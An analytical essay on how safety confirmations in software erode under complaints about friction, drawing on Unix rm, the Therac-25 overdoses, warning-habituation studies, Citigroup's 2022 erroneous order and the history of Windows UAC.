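# How complaints about friction have removed safety confirmations from software

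## What a safety confirmation is and the ways one can be lost

A safety confirmation is a step at which software stops and requires a person's agreement before taking a risky action. The Unix operating system had one in the 1970s in `rm`, its command for deleting files. According to the UNIX Programmer's Manual's *rm(1)* page, if a file was write-protected, `rm` printed the file's permissions, waited for a line of typing, and deleted the file only if the line began with "y". The same page described an option under which "No questions are asked".

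Much software since then has had the same pair, a check and a way around it. Safety confirmations annoy the people they protect because the action is usually fine and the question wastes a few seconds. Software makers hear complaints constantly but rarely hear about accidents, and they can usually stop the complaints by removing the check. This has happened in desktop operating systems, office programs and, most recently, AI systems that run commands on their users' computers. Some checks have survived the complaints, and a few have returned in a stronger form.

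Most safety confirmations are approval prompts, questions on screen such as "Allow this command?". Microsoft's design guide for Windows 7, *Confirmations*, describes the usual form as a dialog box that appears as the direct result of a user's action, contains a simple question and offers two or more responses. The guide recommends it mainly for choices that the user can't make later. A warning tells the user about a danger, and the user can dismiss it and carry on. A block prevents the action whatever the user clicks. A two-person rule requires two people to take part before an action can go ahead, so that one person's error or bad intent is not enough to cause it.

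Friction is the time, clicks and interruption that a check adds for the user. Even a small amount can matter. In December 1981 Peter Langston told a Unix mailing list that the staff at his site had written a delete command for novices, `del`, which listed the chosen files and waited for confirmation. About once a week one of these users came to him, excited to have just discovered `rm`, which did the same job without the extra typing.

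The default setting, which applies to everyone who does not change it, mostly determines how many people experience the friction. An optional check that is off by default protects only the few people who seek it out and turn it on.

A check's performance can be measured by its approval rate or its catch rate, which are easy to confuse. The approval rate is the share of prompts that users accept, whether or not the action is safe. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer, human or machine, stops. Suppose a program shows two users the same 1,000 prompts, ten of which are for dangerous actions. If one user refuses only those ten and the other refuses only ten harmless actions, both have an approval rate of 99%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second has a catch rate of zero. A vendor can read the approval rate from its logs, but the catch rate is much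 harder to measure because someone has to work out which actions were dangerous.

### Five ways to lose a check

A check can go missing without anybody deciding that it should.

1. The vendor deletes it. A proposal on the development site of Blender, a 3D graphics program, *Remove confirmation dialogs Save or Delete*, would have dropped two confirmations because they cost an extra click. (Another contributor strongly disagreed, especially about deleting.)
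2. The vendor changes the default. Windows 7 kept User Account Control, the permission dialog that had irritated users of Windows Vista, but set it to appear less often unless the user turned it back up.
3. A standing permission answers it in advance. A programmer clicks "always allow" the first time a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands itself, wants to run some command, and the agent never has to ask about that command again.
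4. It stays on screen but nobody reads it. Bart Miller, a computer scientist, wrote in 1990 that people who meet "are you sure?" on every command tend to type "yes" without thinking, even when they meant to say no.
5. A machine takes over the decision. Some coding agents now pass each action to a permission classifier, a model that decides in the user's place whether the action may run.

Some ways of losing a confirmation are much easier to notice than others. A deleted prompt or a new default can appear in the release notes. When people stop reading a prompt, the product itself doesn't change, so an auditor who inspects it will find the prompt still in place.

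### The Therac-25

An early case, and still one of the worst, involved the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, a Canadian state-owned company. It could treat patients with either an electron beam or X-rays, and eleven hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada had one. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

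The machine was originally designed to check settings by double entry. The operator positioned the patient and set the field sizes, the rotation of the machine and the accessories by hand in the treatment room. She then went out to a terminal and typed in the prescription along with those same settings. The computer displayed "verified" and permitted treatment only if the two sets of values matched. Operators complained that the typing took too long, so AECL changed the software before it installed the first unit, as Leveson and Turner explain in a sidebar, *The Operator Interface*. An operator could now press the return key to copy a value from the treatment room instead of retyping it, and could complete the entries by pressing return several times in quick succession.

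When an operator filled in a field by copying the original value, the two values always matched, so the comparison could no longer find a discrepancy in that field, but "verified" still appeared.

On March 21, 1986, an experienced operator of a radiation therapy machine at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip since most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed return several times to skip past the other entries, which were right. The screen showed "verified" and then "beam ready", and she turned the beam on. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and a reading that showed far too little radiation delivered, so she pressed "P" to proceed, as operators routinely did. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him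 a second time. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against the 180 his doctors had prescribed. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

The fault was in the software's timing. Once the operator reached the bottom of the screen, the machine began to set its magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program should have checked for edits throughout, but a coding error made it check only during the first part of that time. If the operator went back, changed the mode and returned to the bottom line within the eight seconds, the routine that prepared the beam did not register the change. A separate routine, which moved the turntable that puts the right equipment in the beam's path, did register it. The machine then fired with beam settings that did not match the turntable's position,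 and Leveson and Turner found no sign that the software checked for this mismatch.

What the shortcut contributed was speed. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, and it turned out to depend on how fast a person edited the data. Hager needed practice before he was quick enough. An AECL engineer could not get the error at all until Hager told him to hurry. An operator who had to retype the whole prescription after every error would hardly have finished inside eight seconds, and AECL's own stopgap implies as much: it told hospitals to pull the cap off the cursor-up key, tape the switch open, and re-enter the entire prescription whenever anything was wrong. That put back a good part of the friction. (The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, objected to the letter, partly because it implied that the inconvenience to operators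 outweighed the need to disable the key.)

At Tyler the bug was in the code, and the shortcuts let a fast typist trigger it. The last of the six accidents, at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, came from a different bug that had nothing to do with fast data entry. The software skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a counter rolled over to zero, on every 256th pass, and the operator pressed a button at that moment. For the other three accidents, Leveson and Turner could not establish which software errors, if any, were responsible. They write in a sidebar that the return-key change "was to figure in several accidents", but their detailed account supports this for only two.

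A second convenience, the "P" key, arguably did more direct harm. After a serious fault, the Therac-25 suspended treatment and needed a complete reset. After a fault that the software classed as minor, it only paused, and the operator could resume with one keystroke, up to five times. That keystroke served as a safety confirmation, but by 1985 it had stopped working as one. One therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator in one of the overdose accidents testified that she had become insensitive to them, and that her training had led her to believe an overdose was virtually impossible. Reading the messages more carefully would not have helped much, since the operator's manual did not explain the codes and the overloaded sensors showed a low dose when the true dose was enormous. At Yakima in 1987, as in the first Tyler accident, pressing "P" gave the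 patient a second exposure. The second Tyler patient died after only one exposure, so a stricter rule about resuming would not have saved him.

Canadian regulators had seen this problem before anyone died at Tyler. In November 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, they asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend treatment, which would have removed the option of pressing "P". AECL instead lowered the limit on retries from five to three. It did not agree to make all dose malfunctions suspend treatment until December 1986, after the FDA had refused to accept less.

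This would have mattered less if the Therac-25 had had another line of defense. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, contained the same software error as the one at Tyler. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students arrived, and he eventually traced this to the unusual ways they edited data. Their edits triggered the error, but the Therac-20 had independent protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of those hardware protections in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

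Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue in the accidents" and put far more weight on the missing hardware protection and on poor engineering generally. They also write that the return-key change and the easy editing "enhanced usability at the expense of safety". Both judgments seem right. Double entry was a weak check, and a well-built machine could have been safe without it, but AECL gave it up on a machine that had few other checks.

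### Slips, mistakes and the habit of saying yes

The psychologist Donald Norman was studying such errors a few years before Tyler. *Errors in Human Performance* (1980) divides them into mistakes, in which the person forms the wrong intention, and slips, in which the intention is right but the action comes out wrong, as when the Tyler operator typed "x" for "e". Norman suspected that skilled people are more prone to slips. He called one kind of slip a capture error, in which a person sets out on one sequence of actions and a similar sequence that is more frequent or better learned takes over.

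Norman also watched people use an office copier. Before the machine would run, the user had to insert a plastic card, type a four-digit budget number, check the number and enter a confirmation. One in ten entered the confirmation without checking. According to Norman, the machine could require four digits and a keypress, but it could not make the user look at the number. Checking was a purely mental step that the machine did not depend on, and he observed that errors cluster at such steps.

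This explains why the confirmation on a delete command so often fails. Someone who deletes files every day soon learns "delete, then yes" as a single sequence. Even if they named the wrong file, they have already begun to answer "yes" when the question appears. This is an early account of what later researchers studied as habituation, the fading of a person's response to something shown repeatedly.

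The copier study is weak evidence. It covered one machine, Norman gave no sample size, and a wrong budget number is a minor error. Nine in ten users did not skip the check. Norman described the work as exploratory, and it doesn't show how often people confirm something important without checking it. Ten years later, Bart Miller called the point about "are you sure?" a well-known design principle, but he was writing to ask if anyone knew of a paper that supported it.

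Mistakes are a harder problem because the person reads the question and sincerely answers yes. Signal v. Noise's *Are you Sure?* quotes the programmer Alan Cooper's objection to being asked: "Of course we're sure; otherwise, we wouldn't have asked." Hawaii's false emergency alert of January 2018 seems to have been such a mistake. According to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), the employee who sent it had made a mistake, from his own perspective, rather than a slip. Asking him to confirm was therefore little use. A second person might have known better, but the software let a single employee both issue and confirm an alert. The design also invited slips, since drills and real alerts used the same confirmation sequence in the same words, so every drill was practice in approving a real alert.

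Cooper's remedy was to let people undo their actions. Microsoft's *To Confirm Is Useless, to Undo Divine*, a 2005 column, argued that with a proper undo function, emptying the Recycle Bin would be the only destructive operation left in the system. Undo is probably the better design for files on a desktop computer, since it adds no friction until something has gone wrong. But it doesn't work for actions that software can't reverse, such as delivering a dose of radiation.

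## Why people stop reading repeated prompts

Reading a prompt takes time, and usually the reader gains nothing by it because the action was safe anyway. Whether it is worth the trouble depends on four quantities. The base rate, p, is the share of prompts that concern a truly dangerous action. The chance that a reader will recognize a dangerous one is d, the loss that the reader suffers if it goes ahead is L, and the cost of reading is c. On average, reading pays only if

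p × d × L > c

Suppose one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, a careful reader catches half of those, and each one that gets through costs the reader $2,000. Reading a prompt is then worth $0.50. If it takes 20 seconds and the reader's time is worth $60 an hour, it costs $0.33, so reading is narrowly worthwhile. If only one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, reading is worth $0.10, and the reader does better to click "yes" every time and accept the occasional loss. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even point is one dangerous prompt in 3,000.

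Hardly anyone does this calculation, and most users couldn't, because they don't know p. They go by experience. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, about 78% of people who have answered 500 prompts have never seen a dangerous one, so to them the prompts seem always wrong. Vendors make this worse when they add a similar-looking prompt for a mostly harmless action, because that lowers p for the whole set.

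### When someone else bears the loss

L is only the reader's own loss. Suppose that in the first example a bank or an employer covers all but $50 of the $2,000. Reading the prompt is then worth little more than a cent to the reader, who has no financial reason to do it. The total loss is still $2,000, and whoever pays the other $1,950 would want someone to read the prompt.

The $50 comes from American banking rules, which cap a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer at that amount if the customer reports it within two days. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, used those rules in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) as part of a broader argument that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally. He proposed that advice does more harm than good unless it costs less than the harm it guards against multiplied by the reduction in risk, which is the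 rule above applied to a year of advice instead of a single prompt.

Herley's best example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. About 0.37% of users fell for it each year. If each victim spent 10 hours clearing up, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Experts were telling users to inspect web addresses for signs of a fake. Doing that for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, about 164 times what the average user would save even if it stopped phishing completely. Herley put the direct financial losses at $60 million a year in the United States, or only 33 cents per online adult, and banks generally covered them.

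He was harsher about certificate warnings, which browsers show when they can't confirm a site's identity. As far as he could determine, no certificate warning had ever saved a user from harm. Almost all the errors came from legitimate sites whose certificates had expired or carried the wrong name. He also pointed out that warnings describe the worst case, while users respond to their usual experience, in which no harm follows.

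Some developers took the argument as a criticism of them. Platt (2011), in *Don't Get Me Started*, a column for Microsoft developers, agreed with Herley and blamed the people who write instructions they know users won't follow. Herley was more careful than his title suggests. He thought much security advice was beneficial if you set aside the effort it takes, and he added a note telling users not to treat the paper as encouragement to ignore such advice.

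One good reply to Herley is that a check may have a low base rate because it deters attacks. Herley himself observed that phishing sites rarely used certificates, since attackers preferred going without one to risking the warning. The warning can't have deterred much phishing, because phishers could do without certificates, but it may have deterred some attacks that would have used a false one, even if it never stopped such an attack when a user saw it. If everyone ignored certificate warnings, and attackers knew it, p would probably rise.

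The other reply is that averages suit small, recoverable losses better than large ones. It is reasonable to treat ten hours of dealing with a bank as 2.2 minutes per person, but less reasonable to average the loss of the only copy of a thesis or a company's customer database. A person who could not recover from a loss has reason to put more effort into avoiding it than the average loss would justify. This argument doesn't justify most of the advice that Herley criticized, but it limits how far his conclusion applies to prompts about irreversible actions.

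### Habituation in the brain and in the field

Herley's users weigh a warning and decide against it. Much of the later research suggests that people stop looking before they get that far.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used brain scans and mouse tracking to study how people respond to repeated security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. The team also found that people habituated more slowly to "polymorphic" warnings, which look different each time they appear. Schneier (2015) shared the finding about the drop in brain activity on his security blog, in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*.

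The same group ran a longer study because a single session in a scanner is a poor model of office life. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 20 warnings four times each in the same form, and another 20 in four different forms (with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling, or zooming in). Their eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the decline, and in the brain data the recovery was no longer significant by the last day. The changing warnings held attention better throughout.

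People who only glance at a familiar warning might still make the right decision. Vance and colleagues tested this in a three-week field experiment on students' own Android phones. Every weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from an app store that the researchers secretly controlled. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and had quizzed them to make sure they knew the list. The 102 students who stayed in the study saw an average of fewer than five permission warnings a day.

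At first, students who always saw the same design and students who saw changing designs each rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% among students who saw the same design and 76% among those who saw changing designs.

If the students had only been weighing an app's danger against the time needed to read its warning, the warning's design should not have mattered much, because a new background color changes neither. The design made a difference of 21 percentage points, which is good evidence that habituation is more than the calculation Herley describes. Habituation doesn't explain the whole decline, though. No risky app ever did any harm, so students in both groups may also have learned that they could safely ignore the warnings, which Vance and colleagues acknowledge as a possible "crying wolf" effect.

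The experiment also favored the warnings in one respect, because about 37% of them concerned a risky permission, a base rate hundreds of times higher than in the worked example above. Even so, students who always saw the same design ended up installing nearly half of the risky apps. Other conditions worked against the warnings, since the students had little to lose except course credit and their task was to install apps. Changing the design slowed the decline over the three weeks but did not stop it, and software products usually stay in use for much longer.

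### Prompts that force attention

A designer can also make a prompt harder to answer without reading. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several ways of doing this on people recruited online, who believed they were reviewing games. One game site appeared to need a software update. The installation dialog gave the publisher's name as "Microsoft" to some participants and "Miicr0s0ft" to others. The experimental designs disabled the install button until the user had waited for an animation, swiped the mouse across the publisher's name or typed the name out. Compared with a plain dialog, most of these designs significantly reduced installations of the fake update relative to the real one. A design that only added a second pop-up asking people to look at the name did relatively poorly.

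In a follow-up with a different dialog, a plain prompt stopped almost as many people from approving a harmless request as a dangerous one. When a game asked to store a website cookie, which is harmless, 47 of 82 people agreed. When it asked for access to every file on the computer, 41 of 81 agreed. Among people who had to type out the permission first, only 2 of 28 granted access to all their files, but only 7 of 30 accepted the cookie. Typing made people more discriminating, but it also drove many of them away from a safe action. Doubling a delay from five seconds to ten reduced harmless approvals as much as dangerous ones. The groups were small, and typing was the only design that did significantly better than the plain dialog, and then only when the researchers excluded people who had knowingly granted the access.

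These participants saw only one dialog each, so the experiment couldn't measure the effect of repetition. To measure that, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid people to answer the same dialog as many times as they could in five minutes. One line of text was irrelevant until, without notice, it told them to choose a different answer. Only 14% of people with a plain dialog noticed the first time this happened. Highlighting the line in yellow and black hardly helped. People whose dialog made them wait or interact were two to three times as likely to make an informed choice.

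The team repeated this experiment a year later and added a group that had seen the dialog only a few times. In *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third after heavy repetition of a plain dialog. Repetition also weakened some of the designs meant to hold attention, but the two that made people interact with the critical text itself showed no decline.

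These designs raise d in the formula, but they also raise c. Typing was the slowest design in both game experiments. A vendor could justify that delay for a rare and serious action, but users would hate it on a prompt that appears twenty times a day, and it is the kind of friction they complain about most.

### Rare dangers are easy to miss

Even people who are trying to find something miss it more often when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

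Haste may explain part of this. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let searchers correct their last answer, and they missed far fewer targets. Apparently many people had seen the target just after answering "no", much as a practiced user confirms a deletion before noticing the file name. Wolfe's group later found that letting people correct their answers did not solve the problem in harder searches that were closer to luggage screening.

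Searching a picture is different from reading a command, so the exact percentages don't carry over. If the general effect does, a low base rate makes confirmations less useful, both because there are fewer dangerous actions to catch and because even a conscientious reader is more likely to miss one.

### What a high approval rate proves

A vendor can't conclude from a 97% approval rate in its logs that nobody is reading the prompts. If 97% of prompts are for safe actions, a user who reads every prompt and judges it correctly will approve 97% of them. If only 1 in 2,000 prompts is for an unsafe action, the same user will approve 99.95%, which is very hard to distinguish from approving everything.

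A low approval rate doesn't prove that people are paying attention either. In the game experiment, people who saw a plain dialog refused the harmless cookie 43% of the time, but they refused access to all their files only slightly more often.

Only the catch rate can settle the matter, and real dangerous prompts are too rare to measure it well. If 1 prompt in 2,000 is dangerous, experts would have to examine about 60,000 to find 30 dangerous ones. It is more practical to plant test cases, as Vance and colleagues did with their risky permissions, and count how many the users stop. Their 55% figure is a catch rate. The planted cases should be rare because, if Wolfe's result applies to prompts, users who meet one every few minutes will look more vigilant than they are in ordinary work.

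### The trader and the 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based trading firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated and published their findings two years later.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684. The trader then checked a single figure, which would normally have revealed the error. But a data feed was down, so the software multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the price, giving −58,000,000. The trader had expected to see 58 million, and so pressed "Execute".

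A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The whole list filled about 40 screens and would have taken 24 minutes to read at two seconds a line. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which no trader could override, and the other 646 were soft. The pop-up offered two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader clicked the first, which dismissed all the soft warnings at once without requiring any scrolling. The warning about the size of the whole order was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no figure because of the missing data.

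The length of the list does not seem to be the whole explanation, although the FCA did call the pop-up poorly designed, because the trader also clicked "OK" on a short second prompt. The hard blocks had removed $248 billion of the order by then, and a box headed "Final Trade Confirmation" showed the total value of what remained. It was about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell.

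Habituation may have played a part in the trader clicking through both prompts, but the trader also had reason to think the order was fine, because the one figure they had checked looked right. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The two regulators then fined it a total of about £62 million.

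Citigroup's immediate fixes relied on limits that a trader can't click past. Within two weeks it added a hard block that cancels any order worth more than $4 billion in total, and it cut the limit on each share order from $2 billion to $250 million. Its New York desk had used a block on the total since 2013.

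## Permission dialogs: how complaints reduced the number of prompts

Customers who disliked the safety checks in Windows could complain, turn the checks off or buy a Mac. One of the most hated checks was User Account Control (UAC), which arrived with Windows Vista in January 2007. Microsoft cut the number of UAC prompts before Vista went on sale, again in Vista's first service pack, and again in Windows 7. Many prompts disappeared because programmers fixed the software that had caused them. Others disappeared because Windows no longer required confirmation for some actions that were as powerful as ever, and malicious programs could take advantage of that.

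### Two tokens and a dimmed screen

Before Vista, most people at home used Windows as administrators, who could change anything on the computer. In *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's Windows 7 engineering blog, Ben Fathi wrote that 75% of machines, excluding those in companies and in homes with parental controls, had a single account with full rights. Any program that such a user started, including a virus, had the same rights. Developers came to assume that users had full rights, and many programs didn't work for people with fewer.

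Each running program has a security token, a record that Windows uses to determine what the program may do. When an administrator logged in, Vista created one token with the limited rights of a standard user and another with full rights. Programs normally ran with the limited token. If a program needed to change the whole system, for example to install software or turn off the firewall, Windows showed a prompt and gave the program full rights only if the user approved. Programmers call this step elevation. An administrator only had to click, but a standard user needed an administrator's password or other credentials, so parents could control what their children installed.

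The screen dimmed, and the prompt appeared on what Microsoft calls the secure desktop, a separate desktop that the user's other programs could not reach. On the ordinary desktop, a malicious program might have imitated the prompt or clicked the approval button itself. The secure desktop made it very likely that a person had answered the prompt, though that person might not have read it.

Vista's beta testers had already complained about the number of prompts. Before the launch, Microsoft's Alex Heaton thanked them and listed the prompts his team had removed. The firewall's control panel, for example, had required approval to open, so Microsoft rebuilt it to open without a prompt. Windows also began blocking the elevation requests that some programs made every time the user logged in. Heaton reported that, on average, Vista users were seeing no prompts most of the time.

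Paying customers saw prompts more often. According to Fathi, a prompt appeared in 50% of sessions during Vista's first several months, with a session defined as the time from login to logout, or 24 hours. By August 2008 this had fallen to 33%, and the number of different programs and tasks that caused prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149.

### What users made of the prompts

Fathi quoted some of the complaints. One user disliked being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do". Alan Cooper had made much the same objection to confirmations in general. Another user found the questions annoying but was glad that the children now had to come and ask for a password.

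Home users who were administrators approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after the service pack. Fathi worried that they were approving prompts out of habit. He may have been right, but a high approval rate doesn't prove it, and users still refused about one prompt in ten.

Microsoft got better evidence from a laboratory study, in which only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a UAC prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. The figure rose to 83% with new designs that named verified publishers and showed where a file had come from. Fathi gave no sample sizes, however, and neither study, as he described them, measured how often people recognized a dangerous prompt, which is different from knowing why a prompt appeared.

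Some of the friction came from duplicate prompts. Someone who downloaded a program with Internet Explorer often had to answer the browser's security warning and then a UAC prompt about the same file. The second prompt added little information and made people more used to saying yes.

### Prompts meant to annoy

In April 2008 David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had worked on UAC, gave a talk at the RSA security conference. CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) quotes him: "The reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users. I'm serious." He explained that Microsoft wanted people to stop running as administrators and software companies to stop writing programs that needed administrator rights.

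On this account, the prompts were meant to change developers' behavior by adding friction for users. Suppose an accounting program saved its settings in a system-wide folder. Vista might show a prompt every time the program started, and customers would complain to the company that made it. The company could then move the settings to the user's own folder, which required no special rights. That would fix the underlying problem, because the program would no longer have dangerous powers and Vista would have no reason to show the prompt.

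Repairs also raise the base rate among the prompts that remain, which makes those more worth reading.

The 78% fall in the number of programs and tasks, from 775,312 to 168,149, is the best evidence that the pressure worked, but it probably overstates how much developers fixed. Fathi pointed out that people install less software as a computer gets older. The number of prompts would therefore have fallen somewhat even if no developer had changed any code.

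The share of sessions with a prompt fell by only a third, which suggests that few people used many of the programs that stopped prompting. Windows itself caused about 40% of all prompts. Its components accounted for 17 of the 50 most frequent prompts in the original Vista and 29 of the top 50 after the service pack. Fathi attributed the increase partly to other companies' progress in fixing their own software.

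This strategy took up users' time, and some of them turned the check off. Cross said that 88% of Vista users kept UAC on, in response to the popular belief that frustrated users were disabling it in large numbers. By that figure, about one user in eight ran without it.

### The weaker default in Windows 7

Microsoft gave Windows 7 a control panel with four settings, which it described in January 2009 in Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, a second post on the engineering blog:

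1. "Always notify" kept Vista's rule, with a prompt for every change to the system.
2. The default prompted when programs tried to make changes, but not when the user changed Windows settings.
3. A variant of the default showed the same prompts on the ordinary desktop, without the protection of the secure desktop.
4. "Never notify" turned UAC off.

Microsoft argued that the new default suited people who changed settings often, and that fewer prompts would help everyone notice the important ones. Windows let certain of its own programs gain administrator rights without asking, which is called automatic elevation. It checked that the request came from one of these trusted programs, but it did not confirm that a person had decided to change the setting.

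Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control*, a guide for IT departments, compares the two strictest settings with Vista after its service pack. The comparison separates most of the repairs from the relaxed check. "Always notify" applied the same rule as Vista, so if a task caused fewer prompts at that setting, Microsoft must have changed the task or the rights it required. Any further drop at the default setting came from relaxing the check.

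| Task | Prompts at "Always notify" | Prompts at the default | What reduced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using Windows Update | None | None | Changes to the task or its rights |
| Changing personalization settings | Fewer | None | Both |
| Setting up a network | Fewer | None | Both |
| Setting up backups | Same as Vista | None | Relaxed check |
| Moving files with Windows Easy Transfer | Same as Vista | Fewer | Relaxed check |

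Not every change in the "Always notify" column was a repair to badly written software. Microsoft also decided that standard users could do more without approval, such as pair a Bluetooth device or install a driver from Windows Update. (The guide also lists no prompts for installing software at the default setting. This can't be right for ordinary installers, since Microsoft's blog post gives new software as an example of what the default still asks about.)

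In the spring of 2009, Paul Cook, a Microsoft director of security, told reporters to expect 29% fewer prompts in Windows 7 than in Vista. Computerworld reported that the estimate came from beta and internal testing, and that Microsoft had removed 16 points at which Windows used to prompt. The 29% combines prompts removed by fixes with prompts removed by relaxing the rules on when to prompt. Windows itself had caused about 40% of Vista's prompts, so exempting its own components could in principle have produced the whole reduction.

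### The objection to automatic elevation

Almost as soon as Microsoft published its post, one reader asked how Windows could distinguish a person moving the mouse from a program moving it. Another replied that this had not mattered in Vista, because every action of this kind led to a prompt on the secure desktop, which no ordinary program could answer. That second reader had created a new administrator account in the Windows 7 beta without seeing a prompt.

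Two bloggers, Long Zheng and Rafael Rivera, demonstrated the problem at the end of January. Changing the UAC setting counted as changing a Windows setting, so it didn't cause a prompt either. Their short script sent the keystrokes that opened the control panel and moved the slider to "Never notify". Microsoft at first defended this behavior as part of the design, but promised in February to change it. The finished version of Windows 7 asked for approval before anyone could lower the setting.

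This closed the most embarrassing hole, but automatic elevation remained. An attacker could still find a trusted Windows program that elevated itself and make it run malicious code. Both halves of the administrator's account shared the same files and registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. A malicious program with limited rights could therefore change a setting in the user's part of the registry and then start a trusted program that relied on it. If the setting pointed to the attacker's code, that code ran with full rights and the user saw nothing. At "Always notify", starting the trusted program would normally have brought up a prompt.

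The best argument for the weaker default is that many people would otherwise have had no check at all. One reader hoped it would be just tolerable enough to keep people from choosing "Never notify". If one user in eight had turned UAC off, a milder version that nearly everyone kept might have protected more people. But the argument depends on how many users the milder default persuaded to keep UAC on, and on how often malware used the trusted programs to get around it. Microsoft gave neither figure when it announced the change. It could have reduced the damage by fixing more of Windows before exempting any of it, although that would have taken longer and complaints were already hurting Vista.

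### Administrator protection

Windows 10 and Windows 11 kept the Windows 7 default. Microsoft told developers in May 2025 that it intended to end automatic elevation, sixteen years after readers had objected to it. The company aimed to turn on the replacement, Administrator protection, by default "very soon". Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) acknowledges that attackers can exploit automatic elevation to bypass UAC, and warns that users may see more prompts once automatic elevation is removed.

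Under the new system, an administrator works with limited rights and has no token with full rights in the background. When a program needs more rights, Windows asks the user to approve the action and verify their identity, which they can do with Windows Hello, the sign-in system that uses a face, fingerprint or PIN. Windows then creates a full token from a hidden account that has its own files and registry. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) explains that Windows destroys this token as soon as the process ends. A malicious program can still alter settings in the user's registry, but the elevated program no longer reads them.

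Identity checks protect against malicious software better than clicks do, because software can't easily supply a fingerprint. But people can still give a fingerprint without reading the prompt. If they have to do so many times a day, they may well start doing it out of habit, for the reasons that the habituation experiments suggest.

The separate account also causes friction unrelated to prompts. Documents saved from an elevated program go by default into the hidden account's folders, where users may not think to look. A dark theme chosen in Notepad doesn't carry over when Notepad runs with full rights. Microsoft's own programming tool, Visual Studio, had enough incompatibilities that the company did not support running it elevated with the feature on.

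Microsoft then postponed the release of Administrator protection twice. It first listed the feature in its September 2025 update but later moved it to an unspecified date, as Neowin's *Microsoft delays an important Windows 11 25H2 feature for office PCs* (2025) reported. Microsoft also listed it in the next update, then postponed it again without giving a reason, according to the November 17 entry in the change log of *October 28, 2025—KB5067036 (OS Builds 26200.7019 and 26100.7019) Preview* (2025).

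On January 23, 2026, Microsoft added a note to its original announcement explaining why. It had found "a reliability issue" during testing and disabled the feature for both testers and ordinary customers. That month, James Forshaw, a researcher at Google's Project Zero, attributed the decision to an application compatibility problem. Neither account mentions complaints about prompts. The problem looks more like the trouble Vista had with old software, which still relied on an arrangement that Microsoft wanted to abolish.

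Testers got the feature back on March 6, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026). It began to reach other customers on August 27, but was off by default. In May 2025 Microsoft had said that the separate account made elevation a security boundary, a line that attackers should not be able to cross. But its release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), state that the feature is "not classified as a formal security boundary". This matters because Microsoft generally commits to issuing security fixes when someone finds a way across a boundary. Forshaw had found nine ways to get around Administrator protection silently, and Microsoft fixed them all.

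The latest annual release of Windows, version 26H2, came out in September 2026 and left Administrator protection off by default. Its announcement, *Windows 11 version 26H2 now generally available*, lists the feature among the security improvements and tells IT departments that they can enable it through Intune or Group Policy, two tools for managing company computers. Users can also turn it on in the Windows Security settings, with a switch that Microsoft labels a preview. Home users who haven't done so still have automatic elevation, much as in 2009.

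### Phones and the move to asking at first use

Phone apps have always run with limited rights, so phone makers did not inherit decades of software written to run with full control. They still had to choose when to ask users for permission. Until 2015, before a user installed an app, Android listed all the permissions the app requested, and the user had to accept them all or do without it.

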